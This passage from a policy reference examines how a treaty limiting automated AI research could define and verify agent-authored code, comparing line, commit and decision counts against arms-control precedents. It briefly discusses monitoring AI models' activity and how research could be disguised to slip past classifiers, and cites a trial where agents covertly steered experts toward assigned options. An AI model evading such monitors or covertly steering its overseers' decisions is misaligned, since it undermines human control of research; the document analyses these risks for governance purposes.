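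Small changes in wording can change whether the ban covers a system. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the Beijing meeting by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the ban as covering systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve", among other things, and omits the original's reference to assistance. An agent that needs one person's approval before each merge arguably isn't autonomous, so Berg's click might be enough to keep the agent outside the ban under this summary but not under the original.

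IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* called for developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems won't cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. This would put the burden of proof on Osei's laboratory to show that Berg's approval was real, rather than on an inspector to show that it was nominal.

### Calls to limit recursive self-improvement

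Public calls in 2026 mostly used the term "recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. In his 28 September statement, *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on AI risks, urged countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe. He credited the demand to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, and didn't define the term.

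Several civil society groups had made a similar demand four days earlier. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) objects that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and asks governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold that outsiders can verify. It doesn't propose a number or a unit. If Anthropic's measures became the starting point, governments would have to choose between measuring the code Claude writes and measuring the work it leads, and the two figures differ widely.

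Definitions of recursive self-improvement usually depend on a word or two about the human role. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* describes AI systems that "autonomously" build and improve their successors. The Online Citizen's *Anthropic urges global AI pause as self-improving systems edge closer* (2026) describes a system that designs and develops its successor "with limited human involvement". Berg's approval might take the agent's pull request outside the first definition but not the second, because an hour of review after several hundred experiments is limited involvement by most standards.

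A definition without such a qualifier would cover too much. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist quoted in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, points out that self-improving programs have existed for decades. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a system improves from feedback on its own attempts. A literal ban on self-improving AI could therefore prohibit a standard training technique, even where people made every decision.

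A scale might work better than a single definition. Live Science describes a September preprint by researchers in China that sorts systems into five levels. People lead development at the lower levels, while systems at the higher levels find their own weaknesses, decide how to fix them and eventually improve their method of improvement. This scale resembles Anthropic's automation levels, and both leave open where a limit should fall. The preprint's subject, self-improvement, is also narrower, since a system could do most of a laboratory's research without working on itself.

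Researchers in Washington have begun to work on the definition but haven't settled it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see the start of a feedback loop while others see ordinary tools in work that people direct. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, considers how to distinguish such self-improvement from routine AI development. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) of the research organisation RAND, introduces categories for such activity. It also notes that companies don't systematically report how much of their work they have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far improvements in their models trace back to AI-generated ideas. The last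 of these measures is close to a count of research decisions, and under it the agent would get the credit at Osei's laboratory.

American lawmakers may also have to choose a wording. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Congressman Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Under such a rule, Berg's approval would not be enough without the agency's. This would avoid leaving approval of a laboratory's agents to its own employees, although an overloaded agency could also approve applications without much thought. Stan had not seen the bill, which may define the term differently.

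### A request to pace automated AI development

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that AI company employees published in July 2026, is more cautious. Its 1,224 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague. The letter wouldn't restrict the agent's pull request, because it doesn't define automated AI development and its signatories asked for the means to slow down later instead of a limit now.

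The letter would allow a pacing tool to measure either the speed of progress or the part that agents play in it. METR tried to estimate both in its assessment of Anthropic. Salvaggio reports that METR estimated the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in the last year as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. A treaty that limited speed could use only the first estimate. Its drafters would not need to define authorship, but they would have to rely on benchmarks.

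In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the think tank Institute for Progress recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, at least $84 million a year. It also recommends that the center write guidelines on rapid improvements in AI capabilities and help lead a consortium on verification technology. These steps could produce the people and equipment to enforce a definition, but they would not produce the definition itself.

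The wordings would treat the agent's pull request very differently:

| Text | What decides the matter | The approved pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, Article VIII | The subject and likely effect of the research | Restricted, whoever wrote it |
| Beijing statement | Whether the AI could improve itself without human approval and assistance | Allowed only if Osei's request and Berg's review count as assistance |
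| Brakel's statement | "Recursive self improvement", undefined | Unclear |
| Khanna's planned bill, as reported | Recursive self-improvement and an agency's approval | Unclear, but Berg's approval is not enough |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Not restricted |

### Checks that need no author

If a treaty restricts subjects, inspectors can use checks that ignore authorship. Several of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue are of this kind.

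One method is automated code review, in which an AI system would read the code, experiment logs and research documents and tell inspectors only what bears on compliance, such as that a file contains a new training algorithm. It would flag the agent's method and an identical one by Osei in the same way. But inspectors would have to confirm that the review covered all the code and that the reviewing system was competent and hard to trick.

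Small experiments could escape such a review if researchers ran them in secret. Scher cites a finding that developers created about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight high-end H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Scher therefore also suggests reviewing the code for large training runs to check for relevant new methods. A laboratory that had secretly developed the method behind the 90% saving would risk detection when it tried to use it on a monitored cluster.

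Inspectors could also monitor what people and agents ask AI models to do, using classifiers to flag restricted research in prompts, outputs and tool use. These records would be made as the model works, so they would include experiments that an agent deleted before anyone made a commit, and nobody would have to work out afterwards which lines the agent wrote. Scher doesn't discuss this advantage. Under a treaty that limited only agents' research, inspectors could look for that research in the models' activity instead of the finished code.

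The method has serious gaps. Users or models could disguise AI research as other work, much as people already disguise requests to get around safety filters. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so a laboratory could run one on hardware that nobody monitors. Many AI companies already screen how people use their models. Scher expects that adding AI research to the prohibited uses would be fairly easy, but that proving to outsiders that the screening misses nothing would be much harder.

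A more drastic option is to ensure that no available model can do the research. Chips might run only approved models, or a treaty might limit how developers train new ones. Scher gives the example of a rule that limits code to 5% of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research. There would then be little agent research to attribute. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and models already in use can do some of this work.

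Authorship would still matter if a treaty limited the amount of AI-generated text in training data. Scher mentions this possibility and says inspectors could look for the text with AI-text detectors. Detectors of AI-written code have performed poorly in the tests described earlier, so such a limit would need records of where the data came from.

These checks suit a treaty meant to slow AI progress. They work poorly for one meant to keep people in charge of research, because a ban by subject would stop Osei from pursuing the same idea herself. A treaty that let people do research but limited what agents could choose would still need evidence of who made the choice.

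### Checks that could show who decided

Scher proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with the authorities before they begin, mainly to catch work on restricted subjects early and to prevent violators from claiming they made a mistake. The plans could also show who had an idea, though this use is an inference. If Osei registered the method on Monday and the agent started on Tuesday, the choice of method was probably hers. If her plan said only "reduce the cost of training", she had left that choice to the agent. Patent law draws a similar distinction between a particular solution and a general goal.

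Registration would be easy to abuse without further rules. An agent could draft the plan, or Osei could register 500 possible methods and claim whichever one worked. Research also changes direction as results come in, so an honest laboratory would amend its plans constantly. Scher thinks automated review could be far faster than the boards that approve medical research, but checking an amendment's subject wouldn't reveal who proposed it.

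Records kept during the work could fill some of the gaps. Scher would have laboratories keep records of code changes, meeting notes, and logs of chip activity. He considers this easier to accept than resident auditors but weaker as evidence. One variant is a cryptographically signed ledger of code changes, which would make later alterations easier to detect but wouldn't show whether an entry was true when it was made.

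Inspectors could then interview the staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows its inspectors to do. An inspector might ask Osei and Berg separately why the agent's other ideas had failed and what made them trust the one that worked. If neither could answer, their approval probably had little substance. She couldn't do this for every decision in a laboratory with thousands of agents, so she would have to sample them.

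Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. The statements would be cheap and create more potential whistleblowers, but he expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent violator. A treaty could have the employees attest that people had chosen the experiments.

People may object to having their notes and messages read. Scher observes that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections, so an agent's complete log may be easier to obtain than a researcher's. The agent's log would show what Osei asked for, but not what she had already worked out on paper.

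### How START counted bombers

All of these checks take substantial resources, and none would give an exact share of the work. Arms-control negotiators have faced a similar problem and have sometimes agreed to count by convention, assigning a fixed number to something instead of measuring it.

In START I, which they signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted a limit of 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. A bomber's load can change from day to day, so Article III of the treaty assigned each type a number. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, simplified the rule:

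| Type of bomber | Warheads counted under START I | Warheads counted under New START |
|---|---|---|
| American, equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 10 each for the first 150 | 1 |
| Soviet or Russian, equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 8 each for the first 180 | 1 |
| Equipped only for other nuclear weapons, such as bombs | 1 | 1 |

Beyond the first 150 or 180 aircraft, START I counted the number of cruise missiles for which each bomber was actually equipped.

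Both governments knew the warhead counts were inaccurate. START I allowed the United States to equip a bomber for up to 20 long-range cruise missiles and the Soviet Union for up to 16, so the first 150 American bombers, which counted as 1,500 warheads, could have carried up to 3,000. The rule could also overstate a load, since a version of the Soviet Tu-95 that carried six missiles counted as eight.

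New START's rule, which counted each bomber as one warhead, was further from the aircraft's capacity. Sixty bombers that could each carry 20 cruise missiles would have used only 60 of the 1,550 warheads the treaty allowed, although together they could have carried 1,200 missiles.

START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, whereas New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile and let inspectors check a sample. New START's negotiators dropped fixed numbers for missiles, where they could verify a real count, but kept them for bombers.

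### How the chemical weapons treaty treats mixtures

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a problem closer to mixed code. Factories use some dangerous chemicals in ordinary products, often diluted with other substances. The convention requires declarations from sites that handle more than a certain amount of such a chemical, but it exempts mixtures with a low concentration. Its members had to agree what "low" meant:

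| Group of chemicals | Example | Mixtures that need no declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, highly toxic chemicals | Amiton, a nerve agent once sold as a pesticide | Up to 1%, or up to 10% if the yearly amount is below the level that triggers inspections |
| Schedule 2B, ingredients for weapons | Thiodiglycol, which can be made into mustard gas | Up to 30% |
| Schedule 3, chemicals that industry uses in large amounts | Phosgene | Up to 30% |

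These limits can produce odd results. Suppose one factory processes 100 tonnes a year of a mixture that is 25% thiodiglycol. It handles 25 tonnes of the chemical but doesn't have to declare it. Another processes five tonnes of a 40% mixture, which contains only two tonnes of the chemical, but must declare it because the mixture is above the concentration limit and the amount exceeds the one-tonne threshold for this group.

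The members had difficulty agreeing on the numbers. They settled the 30% limits in 2000 but didn't settle the Schedule 2A limits until 2009, 12 years after the convention took effect.

### Why negotiators accepted inexact counts

An exact count of bomber weapons would have been intrusive and soon out of date. Crews can load a bomber within hours, so inspectors would have needed continuing access to each side's weapons storage bunkers. By the time of New START, neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so a count of the weapons on board would usually have found none. A count based on capacity would have overstated the number by treating every bomber as fully loaded.

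The aircraft themselves were easy to count because they are large, few and visible to satellites, so each government could calculate the other's total from things it could check. The possible error was also limited, since a bomber has room for only so many weapons.

The numbers reflected policy as well as convenience. A bomber takes hours to reach its target and its crew can be called back, so it is less suited to a surprise attack than a missile. Counting a bomber as fewer weapons than it could carry encouraged each side to keep more of its weapons on bombers.

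The main concern with mixtures was the burden on companies and inspectors. If companies had to declare every product with a trace of a listed chemical, inspectors would have to sort through reports on a vast number of harmless goods. Anyone making a weapon from a weak mixture would also have to extract the chemical first. The convention therefore requires declarations of low-concentration mixtures only where the chemical's ease of recovery and total weight pose a risk.

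The draft agreement on superintelligence relies on conventions too. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, though they write that nobody knows what scale would be dangerous. They would also treat a broken AI chip as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction. Counting code of unknown origin as agent-authored would be a similar presumption.

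### Where the analogy with code fails

A concentration limit for code might exempt any commit in which an agent wrote 30% of the lines or fewer. If an agent wrote a new training method in 100 lines, the laboratory could reduce the agent's share to 29% by adding 240 lines of routine human code to the same commit. A chemical company can also dilute its products, but someone would have to undo the dilution to make a weapon, whereas the training method works equally well regardless of how much other code surrounds it.

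The convention on mixtures also relies on every kilogram of a chemical being alike. Total weight therefore gives some indication of the danger, and the members could combine it with concentration. Lines of code are not alike in this way, so neither their number nor the share an agent wrote would indicate the danger.

A rule modelled on the bomber count might assign a fixed agent share to each commit an agent touched. Laboratories could then reduce their counted total by having agents commit a month of work at once. START I also gave governments a reason to change their behaviour, but the negotiators wanted that change.

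Counting the agents and ignoring the code would be closer to the START rule, under which negotiators counted aircraft and ignored what was on board. Each running agent could count as a fixed amount of human labour. With Anthropic's roughly 30,000 running agents and the 5,567 employees in the LinkedIn count that thezvi quotes for July, agents would make up 84% of the company's workforce if each counted as one employee, and 35% if each counted as a tenth of an employee. These figures are rough, since many employees don't do research and many of the agents may not have done any either, but the choice of convention would decide whether the company was above or below a 50% cap.

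Negotiators could choose such a number for political reasons, as they did for bombers, but it would be much harder to maintain. A bomber's capacity hardly changes over its lifetime, whereas a laboratory can replace the model behind all its agents in a day, and the new model may do several times as much research. Someone would have to revise the number with each release, but the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 12 years to finish agreeing on theirs.

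Agents are also harder to count than aircraft. Building a bomber takes months in a large factory, while a laboratory can start a thousand copies of an agent within minutes and stop them before an inspection. It could also merge ten agents into one program that does ten tasks at once, and then argue that it has only one. START I required bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles to be physically distinguishable from other bombers. No comparable difference separates an agent's code from a person's once both are in the same file.

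The chips that run the agents are closer to bombers, because they are physical objects that take months to make and the draft agreement would already have inspectors register and monitor them. A treaty could count each chip that runs a model inside a laboratory as a fixed amount of agent research. Inspectors would still need to know what each chip was doing, because it might also be serving customers. A chip's research output would also rise as the models improved.

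## The same month of work counted by line, by commit and by decision

Applying several rules to the same work shows how much a cap on agents' work depends on what an inspector counts. The following month at Mira Osei and Jonas Berg's laboratory is invented. The team adds or changes 1,000 lines of code in four commits:

| Commit | Lines | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Berg writes an experiment that compares two datasets, and accepts 40 of the lines from autocomplete |
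| B | 200 | Osei designs an experiment that shows a model the hardest examples last. An agent drafts the code, and she rewrites 50 lines |
| C | 300 | Osei asks an agent to make training cheaper. The agent decides to test the removal of near-duplicate examples and writes the code, which Berg approves unchanged |
| D | 400 | Osei asks an agent to rename a variable, which changes 400 lines that people wrote |

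### Six rules for one month

Suppose the inspector has a perfect log of who or what produced each character. She still needs a rule for turning it into a share:

| What the rule counts as agents' work | A | B | C | D | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that an AI tool was the last to produce | 40 | 150 | 300 | 400 | 890 of 1,000 (89%) |
| The same, without autocomplete and mechanical edits | 0 | 150 | 300 | 0 | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |
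| Commits with any AI help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Commits that an agent mostly produced | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| Commits where an agent chose the work | No | No | Yes | No | 1 of 4 |
| Commits that no person approved | No | No | No | No | 0 of 4 |

The share of the month's work attributed to agents ranges from none to all, depending on the counting rule. If the treaty capped that share at 50%, the laboratory would comply under the rules that count agents' choices, missing approvals, or lines with the two exemptions. It would be in breach under any other rule.

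Most of the gap between 89% and 45% comes from the renamed variable in D.

The 45% also depends on the rule counting exempt lines in the total as human work. If the rule left D out of the total, the agents' share would be 450 of 600 lines, or 75%, and if it left out the 40 autocompleted lines too, the share would be 80%. A treaty that exempts mechanical edits therefore has to state whether exempt lines stay in the total, because that choice alone could put a laboratory over the cap.

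### Splitting and retyping the same work

Suppose the agent saves C as ten commits of 30 lines each. The code, the experiment and the result are the same, but the month has 13 commits instead of four.

Suppose also that Berg retypes 16 lines in each of the ten, 160 in all, copying the agent's text exactly. He does this before the commits are made, because Git records no change when someone replaces committed text with identical text. The log now lists him as the author of just over half of every commit.

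| What the rule counts as agents' work | Original month | C in ten commits | 160 lines also retyped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that an AI tool was the last to produce | 89% | 89% | 73% |
| The same, without autocomplete and mechanical edits | 45% | 45% | 29% |
| Commits with any AI help | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Commits that an agent mostly produced | 75% | 92% | 15% |
| Commits where an agent chose the work | 25% | 77% | 77% |
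| Commits that no person approved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The research has not changed, yet the share of commits that agents mostly produced rises to 92% and then drops to 15%. The share also depends on how Berg spreads his retyping. If he had started at the top and worked down, he would have finished five commits and part of a sixth, and the share would have been 54%.

Only two rows stay the same throughout. At this laboratory, AI helps with every commit and a person approves every commit, so those rows no longer distinguish anything.

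The share of commits where an agent chose the work triples because that rule counts a decision once for every commit that carries it out. An inspector could instead count each decision once. A rename isn't research, so the month contains three choices of experiment, in A, B and C. An agent made one of the three in every version of the month.

The agents' share also shifts with the unit counted in real code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) studied 2,802 merged pull requests from AIDev, the dataset of agent pull requests described earlier. AIDev attributes 1,470 of them, or 52%, to agents. The agents' share of lines is smaller, partly because third-party and machine-generated code made up 34.1% of the lines in people's pull requests but under 4% of those in agents' pull requests. These percentages imply that agents' pull requests supplied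 about a third of all the lines, and about 40% when third-party and generated code is excluded. One human pull request accounted for about 5% of the remaining lines. These shares describe only this sample, but they show that agents could be above or below a 50% cap depending on the unit.

The three researchers asked how soon developers change agents' code after merging it, compared with human code, and ran 88 versions of the analysis. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed developers changing code by Devin, the most autonomous agent, sooner than human code. Only three did when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together. For the other agents, the choice of method changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier paper on the same data, found that these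 agents' code lasted longer than human code, but the result depended on giving every pull request equal weight, whatever its size. If a treaty named a unit but no weighting, laboratories could similarly choose how to weight their results.

### What each unit measures well

The three purposes discussed at the start of this reference were to slow AI progress, to keep people in charge of research choices and to preserve human understanding of the code. No unit serves all of them:

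| | Lines | Commits | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI progress | Roughly reflects agents' labour | Reflects labour poorly, because sizes vary | Misses labour on work that people chose |
| Keeping people in charge | Poor fit | Poor fit, unless someone records who chose the work | Good fit |
| Preserving understanding | Poor fit, since people can understand lines they didn't type | Useful for choosing what to ask about | Partial fit, since the person who chose the work may not understand the code |
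| Evidence required | Logs from editors and agents | Git history and reliable labels | Plans, prompts, session logs and interviews |
| Effect of later edits | Any rewrite can change the count | None, unless someone splits or combines commits | None, though someone could alter the records |
| Behaviour it rewards | Retyping and trivial edits | Splitting or combining work | Claiming an agent's idea in a plan |

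*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that models of automated research usually assume research takes both software engineering ability and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. This distinction helps explain the table, because a count of lines or commits mostly measures how much a laboratory uses agents for engineering, while a count of decisions measures how far it relies on their research taste.

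The case for counting lines is strongest when the aim is to slow progress. In B, Osei had the idea, but the agent saved her most of the work of building it. A laboratory that saved this much work on every experiment could run many more. A count of decisions would not reflect that saving, while a line count would at least include 150 lines.

A single line can be worth more than a thousand others, so a line count is a poor measure of how much research the code makes possible. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes the related point that nobody knows how to convert the share of code AI writes into how much it speeds up engineers.

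With more precise tracking, an inspector would make fewer errors about who wrote the lines in C, but still wouldn't know what those lines were worth. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab cite tests in which ordinary blame found the commit that introduced a given word or symbol in 75% to 91% of cases. A version that tracks each word and symbol separately found it in 94.5% to 99.2%.

Commits are a convenient unit because programmers already use them to divide their work. barazany.dev's *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)* describes a trial with 30 to 40 engineers, in which 65% of commits named an AI tool as co-author. The developer who ran it argues that how many units of work an AI delivers matters more than how many lines, and that counting commits needs no new tools. The developer treats 65% as a minimum because some engineers worked entirely with Claude Code but committed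 by hand, so their commits lacked the co-author label.

This figure is a minimum only for commits in which AI took part. The share that AI mostly wrote could be lower, because the labels don't show how much of each commit AI wrote. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab report an audit of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The auditor judged 67.1% to be the agent's work, 21.8% to be mixed and 6.2% to be human, and could not classify the rest. Counting only commits that an agent mostly produced would exclude the human ones, but it requires the same records as a line count, so it loses the main advantage of counting commits.

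Counts based on labels also depend on which labels they include. Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at RedMonk, found declared AI involvement in under 1% of commits to 15 large open-source projects in the first half of 2026. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found 4.13% for the same six months, but it counted four kinds of label instead of two and covered 5,682 repositories. Because the projects also differ, the extra labels may explain only part of the gap.

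The best case for counting by decision comes from the "contribution" that Bodkin and colleagues use in their audits of human understanding. They define it as a meaningful unit of research and development that changes an organisation's products or beliefs. One contribution may include hundreds of commits or agent runs, so splitting C into ten would make no difference. An experiment that leaves no code behind also counts if the laboratory learned something from it. By asking who chose each contribution, an inspector would directly measure control over research.

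Bodkin and colleagues hold whoever directed the work and accepted its results accountable for it, however much of it AI did. Osei and Berg could therefore be accountable for C even though the agent chose the experiment. A treaty could use Bodkin and colleagues' unit, but it would need its own test for who made the choice, because they don't ask that question.

The main argument against counting decisions is that an agent may in practice have made a choice that is recorded as a person's. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a trial of how AI agents influence experts' judgement in research. The researchers secretly assigned each agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than the figure suggests. Still, if Osei picks one of five experiments that an agent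 has proposed and recommended, a record of her choice doesn't show how much the agent influenced it.

Surveying staff is unlikely to settle the matter. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes surveys on how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as setting research priorities, starting training runs and deploying models. Someone would have to identify those decisions and run a survey each time one came up. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's staff survey would probably apply here too.

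### If agents write nearly all the code

A more basic objection is that the unit no longer matters, because agents already write most of the code at leading laboratories. Any cap on lines would then either stop ordinary work or restrict nothing. Suppose people write 100 of every 1,000 lines and agents write 900:

| Cap on agents' share | Agent lines allowed per 100 human lines | Effect on the laboratory |
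|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | Total output falls by 80%, unless people write more |
| 90% | 900 | Nothing changes |
| 95% | 1,900 | Agents can more than double their output |

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, make a broader version of the objection. They argue that measures of volume, including the share of code agents write, have reached their ceiling or soon will. They also expect any ratio of AI work to human work to be inflated from now on, because agents produce so much text. In one of their examples, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read. All that text went into a single result, so its volume is a poor measure of how many research decisions the agents made.

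The objection is convincing against a cap on lines. It is weaker as an argument that the unit doesn't matter, because agents' share of decisions is further from 100%. At Anthropic, Claude writes over 90% of the merged code but leads only 26% of the research and development. When agents did almost nothing, their share was near zero in any unit, but now the choice of unit can decide whether a laboratory complies. Pistillo and colleagues themselves find that companies have delegated decision-making less than other work, and they want governments to track it.

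A line count can also remain useful without a cap, for example as a trend. The ratio of agent-written to human-written lines shows this trend better than the agents' share, which hardly moves near the top. When the share rises nine points, from 90% to 99%, the ratio increases elevenfold, from 9 agent lines per human line to 99. Redwood Research, despite its doubts about the share of code, thinks the AI-written share of merged lines has "some predictive signal" and might be worth tracking.

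A trend is informative only if the counting method stays the same and laboratories record agents' work consistently. In the 5,682 open-source repositories, the share of commits with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. As with the Linux kernel's labels, more disclosure may explain part of the rise. The trend would be clearer in a laboratory whose agents labelled their own work automatically.

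A count could also trigger an inspection, for instance if the number of agent-written lines per human line doubled within three months. If the count was wrong, the laboratory would lose a few days to a visit rather than be accused of breaking a treaty, so an inexact measure is easier to accept. But a laboratory that knew the trigger could stay just below it, so some visits would still have to be random.

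A bill in the US House of Representatives proposes something similar, without a numerical trigger. The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would apply to developers that agree to let a government body test their models before release. On request, they would have to disclose how much AI helped develop the model. They might provide a metric they already keep, an estimate of how much AI did without human review, and an explanation of the estimate. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would also track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own.

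The bill doesn't specify a unit, so one developer could report lines while another reported tasks. Its example of work "without human review" is close to the last of the six rules. Under that rule, Osei and Berg's laboratory could report zero for the month, even if Berg had barely looked at C.

Fist and colleagues suggest linking thresholds to particular activities. A laboratory that exceeded the threshold for a risky kind of automated research would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or applications of existing models. Fist and colleagues don't propose numbers. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what level its own automation metrics would lead it to limit anything.

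A trigger should also apply to individual lines of research, not just the laboratory's average. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an overall share can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task, and they recommend flagging such cases. Agents chose only one of the month's three experiments, but if the agent in C also planned the next two tests, it would be running a research programme. The laboratory's average might barely change if people started enough other projects at the same time.

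Finally, the inspector could use a line count to check other records. If a laboratory reported that agents wrote 60% of its merged code, but the agents' logs contained 90% of that code, she would know the report was incomplete without having to judge what any of the lines were worth.

### Four draft clauses

The clauses below are illustrations, because no known treaty text defines agent-authored code. Each one only settles what counts, and a treaty would add a cap, a reporting duty or a trigger. The first uses lines:

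> A line of code is agent-authored if an agent produced its current text. It stops being agent-authored when a person replaces more than half of it. Autocomplete is not an agent. Renaming, moving or reformatting code does not change its authorship.

The second uses commits:

A commit is agent-authored if an agent wrote more than half of the lines it adds or changes, even if a person approved it. Commits that carry out a single task count as one commit.

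The third uses decisions:

> Research is agent-authored if an agent chose the question, chose the experiment or interpreted the results, even if a person approved the finished work.

The fourth combines evidence about agents' involvement with a test of who decided:

> Work is presumed to be agent-authored if an agent took part in it or the laboratory cannot show its origin. The laboratory may rebut this presumption with a record, made before the agent began, showing that a person chose the experiment and its method. Approval of finished work does not rebut it. This clause does not cover autocomplete or changes that only rename, move or reformat code.

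They give these results for the original month, assuming that people interpreted the results of A and B:

| Clause | A | B | C | D | Agents' share | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 0 of 100 | 150 of 200 | 300 of 300 | 0 of 400 | 45% | B |
| Commits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 | D |
| Decisions | No | No | Yes | No | 1 of 4 | C |
| Combined | No | Only if Osei has no record | Yes | No | 1 or 2 of 4 | B |

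Under the line clause, B depends on how thoroughly Osei rewrote her 50 lines. The agent keeps 150 lines if she replaced most of each one, but all 200 if she changed only a few words in each, which raises its share of the month from 45% to 50%. Berg also cannot claim the 160 lines he retyped, since his text was identical to the agent's. To enforce this, an inspector would have to compare what people typed with everything the agents had written.

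The commit clause gives its oddest result for D. The commit counts because the agent produced all 400 changed lines, although the agent added nothing to the method. Drafters could exempt renames here too, but they would again have to decide whether D stays in the total. The share would be two of four with D included and two of three without it.

Its rule about single tasks prevents a laboratory from splitting C, but people can disagree about what a single task is. If Osei and Berg described A and B as one task, the agent's 150 lines would be exactly half of the combined 300, and the work would no longer count as agent-authored.

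The decision clause is hard to apply to C because people made some of the choices. Osei chose the goal of cheaper training, and Berg decided to adopt the code. The clause counts C because an agent needs to make only one of the listed choices. If an agent had to make all of them, C would be human work as long as Osei's request counted as the question. Almost any laboratory could then comply by having a person write a one-line goal. However, the current wording may be too broad, because it would also count B if Osei asked an agent to interpret her results.

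Under the combined clause, the classification of B depends on Osei's records. B is human work if she wrote down her experiment and its method before she gave them to the agent, but agent-authored if she explained them in conversation and kept no record. The laboratory would also have to keep its editor's log for A, because without it the inspector couldn't rule out an agent. The agents' share of the month is one commit in four with complete records, and three in four with no records for A and B.

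This presumption is a convention, like the fixed warhead counts for bombers, and it will sometimes be wrong. It would also burden honest researchers who work informally, and some would probably start writing plans for experiments too small to need one.

A laboratory could still exploit the phrase "before the agent began". One agent could propose an experiment, Osei could record it as her own choice, and a second agent could then carry it out. The record would predate the second agent's work, so C would count as human research. Drafters could require the record to predate any agent's work on the question. But then an idea Osei developed in a long exchange with an agent would count as the agent's, even if she had rejected most of its suggestions and worked out the method herself. Patent law's test of who conceived an invention could help here, but only if the inspector could read the whole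 exchange.
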